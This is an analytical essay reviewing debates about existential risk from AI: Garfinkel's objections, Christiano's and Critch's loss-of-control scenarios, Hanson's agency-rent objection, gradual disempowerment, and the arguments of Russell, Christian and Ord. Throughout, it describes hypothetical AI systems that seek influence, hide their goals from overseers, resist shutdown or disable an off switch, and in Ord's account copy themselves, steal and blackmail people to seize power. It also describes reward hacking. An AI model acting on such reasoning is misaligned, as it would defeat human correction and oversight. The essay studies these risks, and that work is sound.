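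The argument works best when people can easily judge the results, as they can with a torn sofa. Garfinkel acknowledged a harder case, taken from Christiano, in which an AI system plans cities. Alignment techniques might be good enough to produce sensible-looking plans but not to give the system quite the same goals as a good planner, and the difference might be too subtle for anyone to spot. He called this an "unhappy valley". He also thought someone who wanted to cause destruction might go ahead with a system that no sane developer would use.

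In his answers to readers, Garfinkel said the remaining danger depended on two conditions, and he was sceptical of both. Training methods that seem promising would have to keep producing murderous systems, and people would have to fail to notice this until they had built one.

### Most possible aeroplanes have an open window

The last objection concerned instrumental convergence. Garfinkel accepted the thesis, which philosophers have since questioned, but objected to what people inferred from it. They reasoned that most possible goals would lead a very capable system to do terrible things, that people will eventually build very capable systems, and that there is therefore a good chance that one of these systems will do terrible things.

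The same reasoning gives absurd results for aeroplanes. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and only one has every window closed, but nobody concludes that planes will fly with their windows open. Most possible cars have no working steering wheel within the driver's reach, and most possible buildings have giant holes in the floor. Garfinkel applied the point to his own wishes too. Most of the ways he might want someone to arrange the matter in a room would require tearing up everything in it, but neither evolution nor anything else had given him such a wish.

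The risk depends on whether the process that produces the machine favours harmless designs. Garfinkel thought that machine learning probably does to some extent, because developers improve a system through many small adjustments to its parameters, and as far as he knew a small adjustment rarely makes it do something radically different. This is a good answer to the inference from possible goals to likely ones. But it doesn't show that training produces harmless goals as reliably as aircraft engineers keep windows closed, and a bad goal is much harder to see than an open window.

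In 2019 there was a new reason to doubt that training is so reliable. Researchers, especially at MIRI, had described a possibility they called mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system with its own goal, possibly not the one its designers were rewarding. This is closely related to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended goal in new situations. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he didn't fully understand why this would happen. Evolution may have given humans substitute goals such as food and sex because our ancestors' brains could not represent the idea of passing on genes. A more sophisticated AI system might be able to represent the intended goal, and enough training might then instil it. If not, he expected people to see milder cases before any catastrophic ones.

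A defender of the classic argument can reply that a system with the wrong goal would hide that goal. Garfinkel answered that even a system that is good at deception slips up if there are enough chances to catch it. Suppose 100 systems each try once to deceive people, and each attempt has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 go unnoticed is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Copies of a single model would not be independent, though, and might all behave well until the same moment. Garfinkel's other objection doesn't depend on these odds. The treacherous turn explains why tests might fail to expose a system that wants to destroy the world, but it doesn't explain why anyone would have built such a system.

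His objections partly depend on each other. He acknowledged that his reasons for expecting people to notice deception or wrong goals in time get weaker as progress gets more sudden. Anyone who still expects a brain in a box can therefore discount much of what he said about goals and deception, although his point about aeroplane windows would still apply.

### Wrong, or taken too literally?

Garfinkel did not claim to have refuted the conclusion. He compared himself to someone reading a mathematical proof who doubts one of the assumptions and can't fill in some of the missing steps. The theorem may still be true, and somebody may be able to repair the proof.

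Sammy Martin thought the classic argument could be repaired mostly by adding premises. In an exchange with Garfinkel, he argued that the old arguments were sound in the abstract but that people had applied them too literally to the real world. It was reasonable to argue that capable enough AI would lead to very fast progress, but not to assume that the speed-up had to happen suddenly in one particular system. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* had already separated those two ideas. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence also needed further premises about how people would build AI. Martin compared this to the early days of a science, when a vague picture gets filled in. He thought people should be more confident in the basic ideas because they had survived in the newer arguments.

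Garfinkel agreed that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are correct, and thought the mistake had been to treat them as nearly enough to establish a high risk. He did not agree about speed. Economists have not settled whether growth will become much faster at all, and the classic argument also predicted that the increase would be sudden, extreme and confined to one place. If that is unlikely, the argument has a premise that is probably false, not just incomplete. Garfinkel seems right about this, because speed alone gives no system a decisive strategic advantage.

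Elverlin objected that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. The two may disagree less than this suggests, at least about the brain in a box, because Garfinkel had called that scenario an almost implicit background assumption.

Shah agreed fairly strongly with Garfinkel but noted that the two sides started from different premises. Garfinkel mostly generalised from current machine learning, while defenders of the classic argument started from the claim that any superintelligent system must pursue goals. They would therefore say that if current methods don't produce goal-directed systems, those methods won't produce superintelligence either. Shah saw the appeal of this reasoning but was not particularly convinced. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote to his 2021 report that, for him,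 the basic thrust of the argument had never changed.

### Which arguments persuaded researchers?

Adamczewski had called on people to say which arguments actually motivated them. In 2020, Garfinkel had the impression that few established safety researchers still relied on the classic argument, and that it now had more influence outside their circle than inside it. One reader remembered the history differently and suggested that people like Christiano might have held their views all along and only later begun to explain them in public. Shah said his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

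For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations working on AI safety or governance, in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were the most prominent in earlier discussions and included deliberate misuse and a war that would not have happened without AI.

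Overall, the scenarios came out about equally likely, even though many of the researchers had strong and conflicting opinions. If five people each gave 60% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other four, the median for every scenario would be 10%, although nobody would think the five were equally likely.

The survey supports Ngo's impression that people had come to the same concern for different reasons. It answers Adamczewski's question only indirectly, because the scenario a researcher considers most likely need not be the one that led them into the field. The scenarios also overlapped somewhat. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that data were still lacking on which safety arguments and scenarios AI experts find most plausible.

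The number of arguments has grown. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* begins with one that involves no sudden jump in AI capabilities. In it, people build highly capable agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and lose control of the future to them.

Garfinkel was uneasy about relying on the newer arguments, many of which amounted to a couple of blog posts from the previous year. He mentioned that Hanson had criticised Christiano's account of the danger and Christiano had replied, after which the discussion more or less stopped. He still wanted far more work on AI safety, and said it would be hard to justify spending less on AI safety and governance than five times the cost of the film *The Boss Baby*. But he would not have urged people in other useful careers to switch because of those posts.

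Garfinkel suggested some reasons why the flaws in the classic argument had gone unchallenged for so long. People who couldn't follow a step assumed that someone more expert had checked it, perhaps in a private document. Vague concepts such as "intelligence" and "goal" also make errors hard to identify. For example, Zeno argued in ancient Greece that motion is impossible. Everyone could see that he was wrong, but Garfinkel thought that nobody could say clearly why until about 1900.

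Garfinkel argued on one of his slides that if the community had missed important problems with the old arguments until recently, "we should also worry about our ability to assess new arguments". Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, objected that he and others had noticed many of the problems and written about them. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson, Grace and others had published good criticisms years before. But Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds seemed to have changed many people's minds, and Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

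## How could people lose control to AI without any sudden jump?

The account that Hanson criticised appeared in Christiano's blog post *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano described two ways people could lose control to AI, both of which assume that nobody has worked out how to make AI systems try to do what their operators want. In one, AI systems pursue measurable targets that drift away from what people care about. In the other, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and eventually stop cooperating. Christiano thought that an AI catastrophe would probably not involve one powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

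### Getting what you measure

A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It's much harder to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because there's no quick way to test whether the help succeeded. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure, and he expected machine learning to widen the gap between those goals and harder-to-measure ones by searching through far more strategies than people can.

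Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 600 of them. The city puts an AI system in charge of its police and rewards it for reducing the number of reports. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and so cut reports by 60. A long reporting form would prevent none, but if it lowered the share of victims who report from 60% to 45%, it would cut reports by 150. A system that tries thousands of tactics and keeps whatever lowers the count will adopt the form.

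City officials notice and switch to surveying households. The system then finds ways to lower the survey figures, perhaps by persuading victims that they misplaced their jewellery. Officials ban that too. Eventually the system uses more tactics than they can check, so they buy a second AI system to look for manipulation, which they also have to train on something measurable.

Christiano expected people to cope for a while by improving how they measured success and restricting abuses, until this work also became too complex for human reasoning. Companies would then profit mostly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and advisers would only make investors think their money had done good. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people would be getting richer for a while. A country that tried to slow this down would fall behind economically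 and militarily. People would eventually lose any real influence over their society's direction, an outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper".

### Systems that seek influence

Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Some of these might amount to seeking influence. An influence-seeking system would score well for the same reason as one planning a treacherous turn, because good performance would help it gain influence. For example, a policing system that sought a bigger budget and more authority would have good reason to catch burglars, so its record would look just like that of a system that sought only to catch burglars.

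Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He worried because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence (instrumental convergence), while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was partly reassured because training makes the small adjustments that Garfinkel stressed, so a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Later, though, he thought a little more influence-seeking might raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal would. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it. He had no experiments to support these judgements, and a reader who shares Garfinkel's view of training could reasonably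 put the chances much lower.

Influence-seeking would be hard to remove once it existed. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, then seeming harmless becomes the best way to gain influence. People can catch influence-seeking systems only while they understand more than the systems do. After that, they need automated inspectors, and the same training might make the inspectors seek influence too.

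At first these systems would mostly make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company might take its customers' money and disappear. The main danger would come once society depended so heavily on AI that it couldn't recover from many failures at once. An influence-seeking system would then have more to gain by controlling what happened next than by continuing to cooperate.

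Christiano expected the breakdown to begin with a shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, worsening the disturbance and pushing other systems into conditions unlike those of their training, where they would fail too. Frightened people would make further mistakes. People could rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. People might also lose control without any visible destruction. Generals might find that their automated forces ignored an order, and any attempt to regain control would depend on machines with the same fault.

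### What takes the place of a jump

Christiano's story depends on AI being widely used. He noted that this is less likely the faster takeoff is, and that if takeoff were fast enough, much the same problems would occur inside a single AI laboratory. Gradual progress therefore gives people time to find faults, but also time to hand control of the police, the banks and the army to AI.

The story also depends on different systems sharing flaws. Suppose twenty automated systems each have a 5% chance of failing in a crisis. On average one of them fails, whether or not their flaws are related. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all twenty fail together is negligible, but if all the systems share one flaw, it is 5%. In Christiano's story, the failures coincide partly because a shock puts many systems in unfamiliar conditions. They also coincide partly because influence-seeking systems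 would not have to conspire, since they all have the same reason to stop cooperating once recovery is impossible.

Finally, AI systems must be much more capable than people, though, as Shah had noted in his response to Adamczewski, no system has to be ahead of its rivals. This does not fully answer the objection that people could use some AI systems against others, because that defence fails only if most of the capable systems go wrong together. Shared flaws must therefore largely explain why people could not stop the AI systems, as a decisive strategic advantage did in the classic argument. This seems the most demanding of the three conditions.

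### When no single system rebels

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a similar story with a different cause. In his story, competing technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Companies that automate their decisions negotiate faster than the others, which fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and, with the help of robot factories, come to form a "production web" that can run without anything from outside.

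These companies replace their remaining workers, on very generous terms, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and it is hard to bring a legal case against companies that make consumers better off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

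Critch then changed the details of the story. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Or some governments demand stricter reporting, then relax their rules because countries with looser ones are booming. The ending stays the same each time. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process and compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, said that market roles, such as producer and consumer, explain such an outcome better than the behaviour of particular firms does.

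Christiano thought the main cause was training that gives AI systems the wrong aims, which competition makes harder to correct, whereas Critch thought it was competition itself. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI system might achieve little, because another company would take its place. Critch therefore wanted both to reduce competitive pressure and to make AI systems care about human survival, and thought both were arguably necessary.

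Misaligned AI and competition are harder to separate than this suggests. An automated company whose AI systems served its shareholders could compete just as hard and then spend the profits on whatever the shareholders wanted. In Critch's story, training for business success gives the companies opaque objectives, so the story involves misaligned AI as well as competition. Competition would be a separate danger if companies with well-aligned systems tended to lose, perhaps because consulting people slows them down. Critch's story about war separates the two more clearly, because it doesn't require an AI system with a goal its government did not intend. Two countries each promise total retaliation if attacked and build a system to detect attacks. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone, and the outcome would be the same if a misinformed official gave the order.

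### Hanson's objection

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that Christiano's fear did not fit what economists know about agents, the people whom others pay to act for them. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra gains they get because the person paying them can't see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If a manager produces $100 of value and keeps $10 in rents, a more capable one might produce $200 and keep $20, which would leave the owner with $180 instead of $90.

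More capable agents would leave people worse off only if the losses grew much faster than the benefits. Hanson knew of no support for this in the academic literature, which usually assumes perfectly rational agents and still finds modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old monarch who needs help to manage a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with cleverer advisers. He thought anyone who believed AI was radically different had to show why.

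Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, put the objection to Christiano. He replied that AI systems would earn ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, and so become rich and influential as a group, much as a rising China makes Americans richer in absolute terms but reduces their share of world influence. The serious loss would come later, if AI systems used that influence to shape the future or entered into conflict with people. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer. The shooting clearly harms the employer, but economists would not count it as an agency rent.

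This answers Hanson, but it also makes Christiano's story milder than it first appeared. Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading was reasonable, since the original post seemed to describe life getting worse even without a conflict. The revised version is also close to the concern that AI systems might earn more than people and eventually control most capital, which Hanson had called well known and set aside because he didn't think it was Christiano's.

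Much depends on how large the rents are, because AI systems that earned almost none would probably gain little influence this way. Carlier and Davidson expected rents to rise if the work became more complex or harder to monitor. Competition might hold rents down, since AI systems are easy to copy and an owner could choose whichever one demanded least. Carlier and Davidson concluded that the existing literature provides little evidence for or against these scenarios. After an extensive search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. The results of agency models also depend heavily on the details of each case, and most models assume that courts can enforce contracts. Hanson therefore cannot use the literature to refute these scenarios, but it does not show that AI systems would get rich either.

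Researchers have since applied the same theory to AI agents that already exist. According to a comment under Hanson's post, a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson found that agents built on the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses agency theory and the law of agency to analyse systems that browse the internet and work as assistants. So far, problems like these resemble the ordinary agency failures that Hanson had in mind.

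### Would the harm be existential?

Adamczewski had doubted whether Christiano's harms would be existential. This doubt applies mostly to the story about measurement, in which human values end up as a not especially strong force among many. A small share of an enormous future could still be more than people have today. Carlier and Davidson were not sure why people should care about their share of influence instead of the total amount. Their best guess was that resources are finite, so a larger share for AI leaves less for people.

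In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already includes the chance that people succeed. If he knew that they would fail as badly as possible, he would expect the future to lose close to 100% of its value. The story about influence-seeking systems meets Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe because people permanently lose control, and Critch's story meets it because they die out. The story about measurement meets it only if people are left with almost no influence and can never regain it.

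### Gradual disempowerment

Carlier and Davidson mention in a footnote another objection Garfinkel had to the story about measurement. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, yet life has kept getting better. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give a reason this might not continue. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well because they needed people.

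People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also simply by being needed. Workers have received about 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. A café sells coffee that people like because its customers have money, and they have money mostly because somebody needs their work. Even brutal governments have needed workers and soldiers, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. If AI does the work, institutions no longer face these limits. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say.

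Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes for the economy. In relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but lose influence. If all income went to people at first, and the economy then grew by 10% a year while their income grew by 2%, after thirty years they would be 81% richer but receive only about a tenth of all income. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in what looks like a rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues count even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, which answers Adamczewski's question more clearly than Christiano's post did.

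"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) extends Critch's argument beyond the economy to culture and the state, without assuming influence-seeking systems or a shock. It argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to keep people in control, because the designers face the same pressure to replace people. It accepts that people might still have an income from capital they own or from government payments. But they would depend on the state to protect their property and keep making those payments when it no longer needed their work, and companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence the state.

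In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that this account treats technology as the driving force and people as nearly passive. Its feedback only makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also push back. People act on what they expect to happen, as when a rumour of bankruptcy causes a run on a healthy bank, so the prospect of losing their livelihoods could set off mass movements and political conflict long before AI could replace everyone. Jedlička therefore thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

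These scenarios contain more resistance than Jedlička suggests. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate to stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Christiano expected popular movements for reform, and in one of Critch's versions people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down. But none of them shows that resistance would fail if it began early, so Jedlička's criticism does weaken the claim that disempowerment is the default. His criticism isn't very reassuring, since he expects the conflict itself to be highly disruptive. The outcome may depend on timing, because workers can pressure a company by striking only while it still needs them.

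## How did the books of 2019 and 2020 restate the danger?

Christiano and Critch set out their scenarios in blog posts, but general readers were more likely to come across the rebuilt argument in one of three books. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell blamed the danger on machines that pursue a fixed objective. In *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that people would create something more intelligent than themselves without knowing how to control it. In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the writer Brian Christian started from faults that ordinary machine-learning systems already had. None of their arguments depends on an intelligence explosion, though Russell and Ord both allow for one.

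### Russell's standard model

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks his field made a mistake at the start. We call people intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and researchers have judged machines the same way. Machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply one and the machine optimises it. Russell calls this the standard model, and he also finds it in economics, statistics and control engineering. He thinks it becomes dangerous as machines get better at optimising, because people can't reliably state everything they care about.

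King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he couldn't eat. Russell uses the story in an essay for BBVA OpenMind to argue that getting what you ask for isn't always good. The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew the same lesson in 1960, after a program learned to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. He warned that if we can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that we gave it the purpose we really want.

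Russell's present-day example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Its designers typically reward it for clicks. The software can get more clicks by showing people what they like, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable. If a moderate user clicks on 5 items in 100 but would click on 8 after a year of angrier material, the software gets more reward by supplying that material. Russell blames this process for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a lot to attribute to one kind of software when politics has many other causes, but the incentive he describes is real and could have this effect without anyone intending it.

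A wrong objective matters more if the machine is cleverer than we are. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a passage quoted in a review for the Cato Institute, he says that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now survive only because people allow it. People didn't need to become clever overnight to put gorillas in this position. Unlike gorillas, we design our successors, so the comparison is worrying only if we are likely to design them badly, which the Midas story is meant to show.

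Russell argues that a machine with a mistaken objective has a reason to stop people from correcting the mistake by switching it off. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it's dead, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

Russell treats the speed of AI progress as an open question, whereas Christiano argued that change would be gradual. Russell mentions an intelligence explosion as something that could remove the time for corrections. If one happened before people had learned to control machines only slightly cleverer than themselves, he writes, "the game would be over". He also warns against betting that a breakthrough won't come, and gives an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the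 idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

His remedy is to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

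This would mean rebuilding much of the field. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson thought the size of the task explained why Russell wanted to start right away, even if superhuman AI was eighty years away.

### The off-switch game

The second principle is unusual because engineers normally try to remove uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, showed why uncertainty might make a machine accept correction. In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off; or tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know how much the human would value the action.

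Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −10 to the human, and the robot assigns each a probability of one half. Acting at once and switching itself off are each worth 0 on average. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is worth +10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −10. Waiting is worth half of 10 plus half of 0, or 5. The robot gains 5 on average by leaving the off switch working, because it gets information it lacked from the human's decision.

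The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good. If *p* is the probability it assigns to this, acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10, and waiting for a human who never errs is worth 10*p*. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*). The last column below assumes she errs one time in twenty.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 5% of the time |
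|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the robot is 99% sure of its best guess, it does better by disabling the off switch than by trusting a human who errs 5% of the time. In this example, the robot should wait for the human only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot's best guess. If the robot is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and it loses by waiting for anyone else.

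Sometimes that is the behaviour we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool, and they think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But people might be in the toddler's position next to a much more capable machine. If the machine believes it understands human preferences better than people do, the same calculation would lead it to ignore them. That would be harmless if the machine were right, but disastrous otherwise.

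Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, since a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified reduced the robot's value to its user, and that this value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn elsewhere might disable the switch, find out whether the action was good, and then decide. At 90% confidence, if its research were perfect and used no resources, this would be worth 9, compared with 8.5 for waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time.

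*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and called the original paper's assumptions typically unrealistic. A machine can still have a reason to accept correction without a rule that it must. But the third principle gradually weakens that reason, because a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns from human behaviour. Russell's claim that uncertain machines "will necessarily defer to humans" is therefore too strong.

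### Christian's evidence from ordinary machine learning

Russell argued mostly from how people define AI. Christian interviewed researchers and collected cases in which a system did what its training rewarded rather than what its makers wanted, such as the boat that circled for points instead of winning its race. Two other cases show more clearly how such failures happen and how people catch them.

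In the 1990s, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student, helped train a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The network was the most accurate model the project tried. A colleague had trained a simpler system on the same records, which produced rules people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The records showed this pattern because doctors considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they often sent those who had it straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them.

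Suppose 5% of the patients with asthma died and 11% of the others did, but 30% of those with asthma would have died without intensive care. A model trained on these deaths would predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma, and a hospital that followed it would send home the people who most needed a bed. The prediction would be correct for patients who received the same care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to patients if it did not admit them. Caruana advised against using the neural network. It had presumably learned the asthma rule too, and he was more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Years later he built a model that was both accurate and readable, and in it chest pain and heart disease also seemed to protect people.

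In the other case, from 1998, the researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal. Because the program would almost never reach the goal by chance, they also gave it small rewards for getting closer. They did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. If each metre closer earned a point, a lap that took the bicycle 60 metres closer and then 60 metres back would earn 60 points with no net progress.

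Taking a point from the rider for every metre it moves away fixes this, because a full lap then earns nothing. Christian describes work by Andrew Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada that generalised this fix by tying the extra rewards to the state the system is in, so that no loop can gain points overall. This is encouraging, since researchers found the fault, understood it and fixed the whole class of such loops. But they could see the bicycle going round in circles, whereas the pneumonia network looked excellent by the usual measure. Researchers learned what was wrong with it only because somebody had trained a readable model on the same data.

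Christian's argument does not need an intelligence explosion because the cause of danger he describes is already at work. In his conclusion he worries less about losing the world to machines than about losing it to models, the formal and often numerical descriptions of what exists and what we want. His cases make the topic much less speculative than it was in Bostrom's book. They are strong evidence that objective misspecification is common, but not that a system will resist correction, since Caruana, for example, could shelve the pneumonia network without it resisting.

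### Ord's argument in steps

Ord's treatment of AI takes up part of one chapter, and unlike Christian he goes all the way to an existential catastrophe. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers may well build AI that surpasses people in almost every domain this century. In a 2016 survey that he cites, AI researchers on average put the chance at 50% by 2061 and 10% by 2025.
2. Humans control their own destiny because of their mental abilities, including their ability to cooperate and to learn from one another. By building something more intelligent, we would give up our position unless we had a very good plan for keeping it.
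3. The plan would have to make AI systems obey us or share our values. Nobody knows how to do either. Human values are too complicated to write into a reward by hand, and methods for learning them are still immature.
4. Instrumental convergence would give a capable system with the wrong goals reasons to resist correction, and to hide its intentions until it could do so.
5. Such a system could plausibly succeed.
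6. People would then have lost control of their future for good, which is an existential catastrophe.

Ord describes the fifth step in the most concrete detail. The system copies itself onto thousands of insecure computers, so nobody can be sure of deleting it. It takes over millions more machines, steals money, and pays or blackmails people to act for it. Human criminals have done all of these things over the internet. The system might then gain control of the world by running millions of cooperating copies, developing new weapons, manipulating leaders, or using its stolen computers to raise its own intelligence far above the human level. Self-improvement is thus only one of several routes Ord describes.

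Like the classic argument, Ord's story follows a single system that seizes power. Ord points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each started with the power of one individual and gained a substantial share of the world's power, with only human intelligence. But none of them controlled the whole world, and many others tried to rise and failed. Ord also says little about what other AI systems would do, though they might guard the banks and computers that his system would try to break into.

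Bales and colleagues give two other ways in which AI systems might gain power without radically superhuman ability. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could become very numerous and, if they cooperated, powerful as a group. Or people might simply hand power over, as they do in Christiano's scenarios. Either would support Ord's fifth step. Ord called the case for AI risk the most speculative of his cases for major risks, though he ranked AI as the largest risk, at about one in ten over the next century.

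### The exchange between Russell, LeCun and Zador

Around the time Russell's book came out, Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave humans but nobody has to build into machines. Russell and several others replied on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion.

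In Russell's toy problem, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of interference. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of interference is 1%, leaving the human alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot needs no hatred or love of power to press it.

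Zador questioned whether this was the best plan, since in the real world people who were attacked might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. That risk does lower the plan's value. If there were a 5% chance that an attack would end with people stopping the robot, pressing the button would be worth only 0.95. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador had a good reply to the claim that a robot would kill for coffee, but by suggesting the force field he accepted the more important claim that it might make itself impossible to correct.

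LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. Cars without brakes would kill people, so we put brakes in cars. If a machine still behaved badly, engineers could change its objective more easily than they could change a person's or a company's. As a last resort, he argued, a second machine built only to stop rogue AI would always win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

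Russell objects to safeguards because the list of things to forbid has no obvious end. A penalty of 100 for hurting anyone would stop the coffee robot from pressing its button, but not from locking the door behind it, unless the designers had thought of that as well.

LeCun and Russell also argued about Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped targeting time spent in the app. He thought this was an example of ordinary correction. Russell thought it proved his point, because competent people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. Both readings fit the facts, but Facebook's software had no way to resist the change, so the episode can't show what would happen with a system that could resist. LeCun said that essentially no AI system at the time was autonomous.

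Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to summarise the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, whereas Russell would not accept even the remaining existential risk. This understates their disagreement, since Russell doubted that anyone could solve the problem within the standard model. The researcher Alex Turner later complained on his site, TurnTrout, that nobody in the debate had asked the right question, which is how probable it is that seeking power would be the best plan, given what we believe about the machine's objective.

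### Is a wrong objective enough?

The exchange suggests that a misspecified objective doesn't lead to catastrophe by itself. The bicycle had the wrong objective and rode in circles until somebody changed its rewards. In Ovid's version of the Midas story, the god lets Midas wash the wish away in a river. A wrong objective becomes an existential danger only if people can't correct it in time. Power-seeking would explain why they can't, provided the machine is capable enough to succeed.

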